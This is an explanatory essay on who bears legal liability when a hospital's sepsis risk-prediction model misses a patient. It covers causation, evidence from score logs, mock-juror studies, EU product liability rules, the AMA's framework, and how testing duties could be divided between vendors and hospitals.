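*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), an Alabama case about heart disease prevention software, shows that a contract can help protect a vendor even against a patient who never signed it. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that the court relied on a license that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting the scans. Such a license is evidence that the vendor never took on the task of diagnosis, though it does not take away the patient's rights.

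Some vendors can also raise preemption as a defense. Federal law bars states from adding certain medical device requirements to the FDA's own. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, so their makers can still be sued. The law is unsettled for the De Novo pathway, which covers new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. A vendor that never sought FDA authorization has no approval to base the defense on.

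### Would an alert have saved her?

Even if the hospital should have tested the model, the family must show that testing it would have made a difference to Mrs. Hale. The argument has four steps, and the percentages below are hypothetical estimates from the family's expert.

| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| After a bad test result, the hospital would have replaced the model, lowered the threshold or restored manual screening | Minutes, policies, what similar hospitals did | 80% |
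| The change would have produced a warning around 2 a.m. | Score log, vital signs | 90% |
| Staff would have acted on the warning and treated her hours earlier | Response times for other alerts | 70% |
| Earlier treatment would have saved her | Medical studies, her condition | 80% |

Each step is more likely than not, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%. Jurors seldom multiply probabilities like this, but a defense expert can show them the calculation.

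The second step may be the easiest. If the log records a score of 4 for Mrs. Hale at 2 a.m., when the alert threshold was 6, a threshold of 4 would have flagged her. An expert can also calculate her NEWS from the chart. The third step is harder, because the nurse already knew the vital signs. An alert might have made her call a physician, or she might have dismissed it like dozens of others. If a physician already suspected sepsis and was waiting for a test result, the alert would have added nothing. Whatever delayed Mrs. Hale's treatment, such as a staff shortage, might also have delayed it after an alert.

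Evidence that staff ignored most alerts helps the hospital dispute causation, but it also suggests that the hospital was negligent in letting a safety system become useless.

In the last step, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that 80% of patients like Mrs. Hale survive when treated on time and 65% survive when treated six hours late. The family's expert will testify that she would probably have lived with prompt treatment, because her chance of survival would have been 80%. The hospital's expert will answer that the delay probably did not cause her death. Of every 100 such patients treated late, 35 die, and about 20 of those would have died even with prompt treatment. The delay accounts for the other 15, or 43% of the deaths. Courts have often accepted the first calculation, but the second takes into account that she died.

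Loss-of-chance rules change the result for patients who were already unlikely to survive. If prompt treatment would have given Mrs. Hale a 45% chance of survival and the delay reduced it to 30%, her family recovers nothing under the traditional rule, because she would probably have died anyway. Massachusetts treats the lost chance as the injury. Under *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a court there would multiply the full damages by the 15 percentage points she lost. If the full damages were $4 million, the family would receive $600,000. Other states, including Texas, have rejected this approach.

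Under this rule, the family must still prove that better testing would probably have led to earlier treatment before they can rely on the patient's reduced chance of survival.

Mello, the Stanford law professor, suggests in the Stanford HAI article that a poor model nobody can explain may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that an opaque model caused the harm. A missed alert is partly an exception, because a log of scores and times can show that the alert did not fire even if nobody can explain why.

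### Logs and validation reports as evidence

Once a suit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The family would request Mrs. Hale's scores, the inputs behind them, the model version, the threshold, and any record of an alert. These records could change whom the family blames. If a lactate result never reached the model, the data connection may have failed. If all the inputs arrived and the score stayed low, the model's design or threshold becomes more suspect. If the score crossed the threshold but the alert went to an empty workstation, the problem was the alert's delivery rather than the model.

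Kumar and Cornacchio (2026) write in *AI in Healthcare: Familiar Liabilities, New Causes* that a complete log can establish what happened, but proving why harm occurred still depends on the patient's condition and the clinicians' judgment. They also point out that the vendor may hold the evidence about a system's validation, design limits and warnings. A patient's family can subpoena a vendor it has not sued, but it cannot recover a log that the vendor has deleted.

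When a hospital can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and it should tell the vendor to do the same. If electronic evidence is lost because the hospital failed to preserve it, a federal court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. If the hospital destroyed the records to keep them out of the case, the court can instruct jurors to assume that they were unfavorable to the hospital.

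An expert could introduce the published study in testimony and explain whether its patients and methods resemble the hospital's. The study can also show that the hospital had notice of a possible problem. It is weaker evidence that the model was inaccurate at this hospital, so the family will want a local analysis. Their expert may use the hospital's logs to run that analysis, which the hospital never did, and show the jury the results.

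### Does monitoring create liability?

Some hospital lawyers worry that a test showing poor sensitivity will give plaintiffs proof that the hospital knew about a danger. This worry has some basis, because a hospital that knows its alert misses most cases and changes nothing is in a worse legal position than one that never tested it. In some states, a jury can also award punitive damages if it finds that the hospital consciously disregarded a serious risk.

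But negligence also covers what a hospital should have known, and the study had been public for two years. In *Brodowski v. Ryave* (2005), a Pennsylvania appeals court reasoned that a hospital has constructive notice when it lacks actual notice because it failed to supervise. A hospital that avoids measuring a model's performance to stay ignorant should expect to face the same argument.

| What the hospital did before Mrs. Hale's admission | Position in a suit over the model |
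|---|---|
| Never tested it | Weak, because the study gave it reason to test |
| Found 33% sensitivity and changed nothing | Weakest, with a possible claim for punitive damages |
| Found 33% sensitivity, restored nurse screening and planned a replacement | Much stronger, though it still answers for a nurse who failed to screen |

Monitoring therefore increases liability mainly when nobody acts on the results. When somebody does, it prevents some injuries, and with them some lawsuits.

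Evidence rules give the hospital some protection. Under the federal rule, which many states follow in some form, the family cannot use a repair made after Mrs. Hale's death to prove that the hospital was negligent. The rule does not necessarily cover the investigation that led to the repair. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization can be privileged, but the medical record and the original score log are not. The hospital should get legal advice on how to set up a review, but should not use this as a reason to postpone the review.

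### What courts have decided

Court decisions about clinical software are rare. HIT Consultant cites a 2024 analysis that found 51 court cases involving software-related patient injuries, including cases about defects in drug management systems and errors in clinical decision support. Most malpractice claims settle, usually without a public ruling on the software.

In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a surgical robot displayed error messages during an operation, and the surgeon had to finish with other equipment. Kumar and Cornacchio report that a court ruled against the patient before trial and an appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2010. The patient had shown that the robot malfunctioned, but he had no evidence linking the malfunction to his injuries. Mrs. Hale's family would lose for the same reason if they proved only that the alert did not fire.

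In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), the family of a woman who suffered brain damage after surgery sued Cerner, a health records vendor. They alleged that the confusing design of its ordering software had prevented the continuous oxygen monitoring her doctor wanted. A federal appeals court revived the case after a lower court had ruled for Cerner. The appeals court did not find Cerner liable, but the decision shows that a clinician's involvement does not automatically end a claim against a software company.

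Suits over Acclarent's TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery, may test how far AI output can be blamed for a surgeon's error. According to Kumar and Cornacchio, patients allege that the system misidentified anatomy and contributed to strokes. The suits concern surgery rather than prediction.

The same article describes a complaint that names "managing agents, informatics personnel, and vendor-facing staff" generically as defendants, which could alarm hospital IT staff. A patient filed the complaint, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, in San Diego on November 26, 2025. It concerns a recording tool, not risk scores. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) identifies the tool as Abridge, which records visits and drafts clinical notes. *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (Fisher Phillips,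 2025) describes claims about recording without consent, sending medical information to the vendor, and false statements in charts that patients had agreed.

A similar suit from April 2026, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, also concerns Abridge. The filing, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), names three health care organizations and 100 unidentified "Does", placeholders that California lawyers use for defendants they may add later. It does not mention informatics staff when describing the parties, and the plaintiffs expressly disclaim class-wide recovery for personal injuries. Neither case supports the idea that an analyst will be personally liable for a missed sepsis alert, but they suggest that lawyers will ask for configuration records and training materials, and that the people who wrote them may have to testify.

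Mello notes in the Stanford HAI article that patients who feel inadequately informed about a tool can add a claim for breach of informed consent to a malpractice suit. Mrs. Hale's family would find this claim hard to win, since they would normally have to show that knowing about the alert would have changed a decision about her care.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

With so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. A team led by Michael Bernstein at Brown gave more than 1,300 people a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned participants to versions without AI, with AI that agreed or disagreed with the radiologist, and with or without information about the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)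 gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The second row is closest to Mrs. Hale's case, because the alert and the clinicians both missed her sepsis. The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so a silent alert may not help her nurse much. Information about the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong, reduced the figure to a third. Because sepsis is uncommon, a defense lawyer could truthfully tell jurors that about 95% of the stays Epic's first model left unflagged at Michigan did not involve sepsis. The family's lawyer should make sure jurors also hear the model's sensitivity,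 which was 33%.

Jurors' judgments can also depend on whether clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% thought she had breached the duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A hospital might similarly reduce its staff's risk of liability by having nurses assess patients before they look at the score, though nobody has tested this with a sepsis alert.

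Other experiments concern treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The case concerned a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, and participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7.

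Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to physicians who accepted advice to give standard care and 4.74 to those who rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were close, at 5.16 and 5.03. The German physicians, who represent the court-appointed experts that often decide such cases in Germany, responded in a broadly similar way. These results challenge the theory that physicians take a large legal risk whenever they follow unusual AI advice. They also suggest that a clinician who ignores a correct sepsis alert will face more legal risk than one who never received it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports another finding that disagreeing with AI may make a malpractice suit harder for a physician to win.

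The participants in these experiments read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate. Tacconelli and colleagues also told their participants that causation was not in dispute, but Mrs. Hale's family would find causation the hardest element to prove. All these experiments measured blame for physicians, so they give little indication of what jurors would think of a hospital that had never tested its model.

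### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Models already on sale by then remain under the 1985 directive unless a later update substantially modifies them.

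If Mrs. Hale had died in an EU hospital that used a model covered by the new rules, her family could claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. They would have to prove that the model was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed case of sepsis would not prove that the model was defective, but an undisclosed tendency to miss most septic patients might. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, such as one caused by an update it controls.

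The directive makes the family's case easier to prove in two ways. First, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. Second, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The family would probably still need medical evidence about what earlier treatment could have achieved.

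A hospital that only uses a model is not legally its manufacturer, but it could become one by substantially modifying the model outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital that wants to retrain a model should therefore get the vendor's agreement on how to do it. Other claims against hospitals remain a matter of national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

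National rules differ considerably. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that Italy's Law 24/2017 bases health care liability on patient safety, organizational responsibility, professional conduct and adherence to guidelines. French public hospitals can be liable for defective equipment even when they are not at fault. *Dutrueux* (2011) concerned a 13-year-old burned by a heated mattress during surgery. The EU's Court of Justice held that the earlier product directive did not prevent such no-fault liability, provided that the patient could still sue the producer.

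Under the new directive, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the family by arguing that the hospital should have tested the model. After paying the family, it can seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, and the missing local test would be evidence in that dispute.

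## Who should do the checking and carry the loss

Mrs. Hale's hospital had never tested its sepsis model, and many real hospitals haven't tested their models either. In the 2023 national survey of hospital information technology, 65% of hospitals (1,696) used predictive models within the health record, according to the *Health Affairs* study that MedTech Dive summarizes. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. The researchers concluded that more hospitals should do both. Physicians, hospitals and vendors disagree about who should do this testing and who should bear the loss when nobody has done it.

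### What hospitals report doing

The newest federal figures look much better. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The share of all hospitals checking accuracy would have risen from about 40% to 58% in one year.

Some of that rise is probably real, especially for bias, because hospitals were preparing for the federal non-discrimination duty that began in May 2025. But the two years' figures seem to count different things. The 2023 figure covers only tests on a hospital's own data. The 2024 figures come from a brief by Chang and colleagues (2025) for ASTP, the federal health technology office. Its summary doesn't limit them to such tests, and adds that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital with six models might have answered yes after evaluating one, perhaps by reading the vendor's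 validation report. The 61% is therefore the better guide to local testing, although it is also self-reported.

Sepsis alerts probably get more attention than the average model. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals predicting inpatients' risks were more likely to test locally than those using models for billing or outpatient follow-up. The *Health Affairs* researchers also found more local testing at hospitals that built some of their own models, belonged to a health system or had high operating margins. A hospital that employs developers already has people who can retrieve scores and match them with outcomes, but a hospital that buys all its models may not.

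Small hospitals are also less likely to have the models. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and usually at least 35 miles from another hospital, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. So did 56% of rural hospitals and 81% of urban ones. Use also varied by record vendor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* puts it at 90% among customers of the leading vendor and 50% among all other hospitals.

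The workload is also growing. The *Health Affairs* and ASTP counts covered predictive models, but *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that by 2025 more hospitals had adopted generative AI than predictive AI. At many hospitals, the same few analysts will have to check both.

Nobody has published a reliable price for a local test, so the budget here is invented. If a test takes 300 hours of an analyst's time and 100 hours of IT work at $80 an hour, plus 60 hours of chart review by clinicians at $150 an hour, it costs $41,000. That is about $43 per septic patient for a hospital with 960 such patients a year, and about $430 per septic patient for a hospital with 96. The smaller hospital also gets a less precise result.

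### The case for the hospital

Only the hospital knows which of its patients turned out to have sepsis, when the lactate result reached the record, and whether the night nurse had time to respond. A vendor can run excellent tests at ten other hospitals and still miss a fault in this hospital's laboratory feed.

The hospital also sets the threshold for alerts, chooses the wards where the model is used and decides whether nurses keep screening by hand. It can switch the alert off immediately, while a vendor may need weeks to investigate. The hospital has less reason than the vendor to choose a counting method that makes the model look better.

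### The case for the vendor

Some faults exist before any hospital buys the model. Epic knew which outcome label and inputs its first sepsis model used, so one careful test for label leakage at Epic could have spared hundreds of customers from having to find the problem themselves. If 400 hospitals each paid $41,000 for a local test, they would spend $16.4 million in total, much of it to answer the same questions.

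The vendor is usually the only party that can repair the model, and it earns money from every hospital that uses it. It can also spread losses across its customers. Two $4 million verdicts a year would add $20,000 to the annual fee of each of 400 customers, whereas one such verdict could ruin a small hospital with poor insurance. Spreading losses works less well after a bad update, which could injure patients at all 400 hospitals in the same month.

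Putting the loss on the vendor would also change what it builds, because a company that pays for missed cases has a reason to find its model's weaknesses and disclose them before the sale. If a broad disclaimer and a low liability cap protect the vendor, its only incentive to do this is its reputation. That incentive seems weak, since many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's model for years after the Michigan study.

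### The case for shared laboratories and regulators

In a December 2023 article in *JAMA*, Nigam Shah of Stanford, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic and others proposed a nationwide network of "assurance laboratories". A vendor would submit its model, and a laboratory would test it on patient data from several health systems and publish the results. A hospital with no analyst could then read an independent report on a model before buying it. The Coalition for Health AI took up the idea and in 2024 drafted rules for certifying the laboratories.

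A small hospital has clear reasons to use a laboratory, which can assemble records from thousands of septic patients, compare competing products on them, and keep its staff busy all year. The certification that the Joint Commission plans would not replace this testing, because it would cover a hospital's procedures rather than the accuracy of any product.

Critics in Congress worried that established companies and large health systems would be evaluating their smaller competitors. That is a real danger if the health systems that run the laboratories also develop or invest in AI. Outside funding and published methods would reduce it. A laboratory's data could also be unrepresentative, since academic hospitals have the most data to contribute and small rural hospitals have the least. AMIA (2026), the professional association for medical informatics, lists limited access to representative data,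 weak infrastructure and an unprepared workforce among the main barriers to AI in clinical care. It has asked the federal government to help pay for implementation.

Regulators, unlike laboratories, can order a product off the market. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. But that framework would not cover a readmission score that doesn't meet the definition of a device. Federal policy on such tools has been moving toward less regulation, with the repeal of the disclosure rule in the last week of December.

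### Why clinicians object to being the last safeguard

Most vendor terms leave the final decision to the clinician. That sounds reasonable for advice a doctor can examine, such as a suggested drug, but it makes little sense for a fault she can't see. If a sepsis score is low because a lactate result never arrived, the doctor sees only a low number or no alert. To catch the error, she would have to check every input for every patient, and then the score would save her no work.

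Few clinicians expected this role. Erin Silvertooth, a physician writing for KevinMD, describes clicking "I agree" on a software update without reading the terms. She now reads them, calling them "the most honest risk disclosures in digital health", because the lawyers who write them have worked out who will be liable.

Clinicians can fairly refuse to answer for a hidden fault in a model, but that doesn't excuse missing what was on the chart. Mrs. Hale's nurse had recorded a fast heart rate, fast breathing and a fever, all of which call for action with or without software.

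### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, proposed a framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI. The AMA says it is calling for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. According to Vaidya, the framework gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Its central argument is that physicians should not have to stand between AI and the patient when they don't control much of the development and deployment.

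Under that principle, a physician using a sepsis alert would be responsible for her examination and her response to the alert. The vendor would be responsible for the model's design and any weaknesses it did not disclose. The hospital would be responsible for the threshold, the data feed and the decision to keep using the model. Some faults would still be hard to assign to one party, for example when the vendor gave vague instructions for connecting the laboratory feed and the hospital guessed wrong.

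Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Physicians have most reason to object to clauses that make the customer cover the vendor's losses. These clauses undo the division of responsibility, because a vendor at fault for a faulty design can still make the clinic that bought it pay. A large health system might accept such a clause in return for a lower price, but a four-doctor practice probably won't have read it.

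The idea of matching liability to control predates the framework. Under the AMA's standing policy on AI, reprinted in a 2026 resolution, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Anyone who mandates an AI system in a way that keeps users from reducing its risks should also bear the resulting liability.

Bettelheim reports that the association went further in November, asking for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the association would hold that organization responsible for harmful errors.

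The insurance and disclosure proposals would also help hospitals, because they would give every buyer by law what only large ones can now negotiate. The rule on mandatory use suits sepsis alerts, which a nurse or doctor usually can't opt out of. The liability shield is harder to assess, because its effect depends largely on what "as intended" means. It would be fair to shield a physician who relied on a lab value that the software displayed wrongly, but shielding one who ignored a blood pressure of 80 because there was no alert would protect the carelessness that malpractice law exists to deter.

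The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians, and its proposals consistently reduce their legal exposure. It opposed the Section 1557 provision on decision support tools, which requires reasonable efforts from physicians as well as hospitals. An AMA statement of principles calls the provision a "sweeping liability proposal". The AMA's concern about small practices was reasonable, since they are no better equipped than small hospitals to test an algorithm for bias. But if physicians, hospitals and vendors all pass the duty to someone else, nobody will test the model.

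In an earlier brief on state policy, the AMA noted that physicians may also face liability for not using AI. A law that shields them only when they use it would not solve this problem. If a doctor overrides a sepsis alert and is wrong, there is a record that she was warned, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest that this will count against her. A law that protected only doctors who followed the software would encourage them to treat patients for sepsis even when they believed the patients did not have it.

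### How the others reply

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, according to Bettelheim, and say that flaws are hard to identify because many systems are "black boxes." That is a good reason for the vendor to explain why a score fell short, but a hospital can still detect the shortfall itself, because measuring sensitivity takes only scores, times and outcomes. Hospitals have a stronger argument for leaving this work to vendors when they lack the staff to do it. The hospitals' own trade group, the American Hospital Association, seems to accept that hospitals should do part of the monitoring. Its *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes oversight of predictive models as a growing priority for hospital boards, and advises hospitals to set up multidisciplinary oversight early.

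Device makers resist new duties too. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That is a good reason to monitor a scheduling tool less than a sepsis alert, but not a reason to oppose monitoring the sepsis alert, since a missed case can be fatal. Vendors have a stronger argument that they don't control some of what affects a model's performance, such as the threshold a hospital sets and its data feeds.

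For a patient's lawyer, the main danger in these proposals is that they remove the easiest defendant to sue. A malpractice claim against a physician follows familiar rules and juries understand it, while a product liability claim against the vendor is much harder to prove. If legislators shield the physician without making the other claims easier, some patients who would now receive compensation will get none. Mrs. Hale's family would also lose a way to hold the hospital responsible if the law eliminated the underlying claim against its employed physician.

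Glenn Cohen, a legal scholar at Harvard, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the product caused the harm. The defendants may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted liability among them. In the same article, Michelle Mello, another legal scholar, says courts are well equipped to resolve the legal questions. Both can be right, since courts can take ten years of litigation to develop good rules, and patients in the early cases can go uncompensated in the meantime.

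Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, who studies the social effects of algorithms, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama decision in favor of HeartWise runs against that trend, and courts have yet to apply either approach to a risk score that failed to flag a patient.

### Can a test elsewhere replace a local one?

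The evidence suggests that a model's absolute accuracy in one place does not reliably predict its absolute accuracy in another, which limits how much of the checking vendors and laboratories can do for hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's model needed a different threshold at each health system to catch the same share of septic patients, and Emory could not have learned from a laboratory report which one it needed.

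Comparisons between models seem to hold up better from one hospital to another. In that study, version 2 beat version 1 at every site, so a hospital in a fifth city could reasonably have expected the same. A laboratory could therefore tell small hospitals which of two products is probably better, even if it couldn't tell them how many false alarms to expect. But rankings can also differ between studies. The Epic Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS, a free score, at Yale, but had seemed to do better in two earlier studies.

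The nine-hospital study linked version 1's performance to each hospital's mix of patients, so a laboratory with enough sites might be able to use that mix to estimate a model's accuracy at a given hospital. Nobody has shown that such estimates are accurate enough to replace a local test, and they could not detect a broken data feed.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Shah and Michael Pencina of Duke helped write both the proposal for shared laboratories and the case for recurring local validation. A laboratory can reject bad products before hospitals spend money on them, and each hospital can then run a smaller test to set its threshold and check its data. The camps still disagree about hospitals that can't run even the smaller test.

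### Would a duty to test protect patients at small hospitals?

The American Hospital Association warns that when rural and independent hospitals that serve vulnerable patients fall behind in technology, their care can fall behind too. If the law barred hospitals from using sepsis models they had not tested, many of these hospitals would give up their models or never buy one. Whether their patients would lose anything depends on how good the models are and what would replace them.

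No study has compared outcomes at small hospitals with and without a vendor's sepsis alert. The most encouraging result is the drop of 1.9 percentage points in San Diego's sepsis death rate after the COMPOSER model went live. The same drop at a rural hospital with 96 septic patients a year would mean almost two fewer deaths a year. But the model may not have caused that drop, and it sent unusually few alerts.

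Suppose an untested model saves two lives a year at half of small hospitals and none at the other half. A hospital that buys one without testing it can expect to save one life a year on average, so a ban would mean one more death a year. Now suppose nurses stop screening patients by hand because they trust the alert, and as a result three more patients die each year at each hospital where the model doesn't work. The average is now a loss of half a life a year, so the ban would protect patients.

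These numbers are invented, but they show why manual screening matters so much to this dispute. If nurses keep screening, a useless model wastes their time and does little other harm, so the case for a strict duty to test is weak. Without screening, an untested model can be worse than none. A small hospital that can't afford a $41,000 test can usually afford to keep using NEWS. A ban would then deprive its patients only of whatever the vendor's model adds to NEWS, which was nothing for two of the three vendor scores at Yale.

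A hospital's duty could also depend on its resources. Checking that lab results arrive and counting the alerts each day takes little staff time, and neither needs a statistician. A group of small hospitals could share one analyst for the remaining checks. The kind of federal funding AMIA asks for would help their patients more than a rule the hospitals can't meet.

### Who can prevent the harm at least cost?

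In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party has a reason to take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it would prevent. The AMA's standing policy on AI uses much the same reasoning. For risk scores, who could have avoided the loss most cheaply depends on what went wrong.

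| Fault | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model was trained on a poor outcome label | Vendor | One correction serves every customer |
| The model ranks cancer patients badly | Vendor, with results from its customers | Few hospitals have enough such patients to find out alone |
| An update makes the scores worse | Vendor | It can test the update before release |
| A laboratory result stops reaching the model | Hospital | Its software can count missing inputs the same day |
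| The threshold is wrong for local patients | Hospital | The answer is in its own records |
| Nurses stop screening because they trust the alert | Hospital | It sets the policy |
| A clinician ignores obvious signs of sepsis | Clinician | The signs are at the bedside |

No party comes first in every row, which counts against putting the whole loss on one of them. A hospital would save money by neglecting its data feeds if the vendor always paid, and a vendor that never paid would have little reason to replace a bad outcome label.

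Costs also depend on how much the vendor helps hospitals with testing. Suppose a vendor spends $2 million on software that cuts the cost of each hospital's test from $41,000 to $12,000. For 400 hospitals, the total falls from $16.4 million to $6.8 million, including the software. It is then cheapest for the vendor to build the tool and each hospital to run it with its own choice of outcome label. Epic's seismometer is a step toward this, though no one has published how many hours it saves.

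A formula from American negligence law gives a rough check on whether the hospital's share is worth its cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault, and repairing the fault prevents one death a year at the hospital with 960 septic patients. If a death counts as a $4 million loss, the test is worth $800,000 in the first year and costs $41,000. At the hospital with 96 septic patients, it is worth $80,000, about twice its cost. If the chance of finding a fault were 10% instead, the small hospital would roughly break even, and the test would still be worth about ten times its cost at the large one.

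The least-cost argument gives large hospitals no excuse for skipping tests, and it supports cheaper or shared tests for small ones. It helps less after an injury, when nobody may know what went wrong. A missing alert can come from a bad model, a broken data feed or a poorly chosen threshold, and a party that kept no records benefits from the uncertainty. A court or legislature could remove that advantage by presuming that whoever controlled the missing evidence was at fault. The vendor would then pay if it had deleted the score log, and the hospital would pay if it had never kept one.

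Some losses would remain even if everyone did their part. A model that misses 40% of septic patients will miss a few who have no clear signs for a nurse to see, and their families would get nothing under negligence law. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines, regardless of fault, from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. A charge on each license for a risk score could finance a similar fund. But its administrators would have to distinguish deaths that an alert could have prevented from deaths that sepsis would have caused anyway, which was also the hardest part of Mrs. Hale's case.
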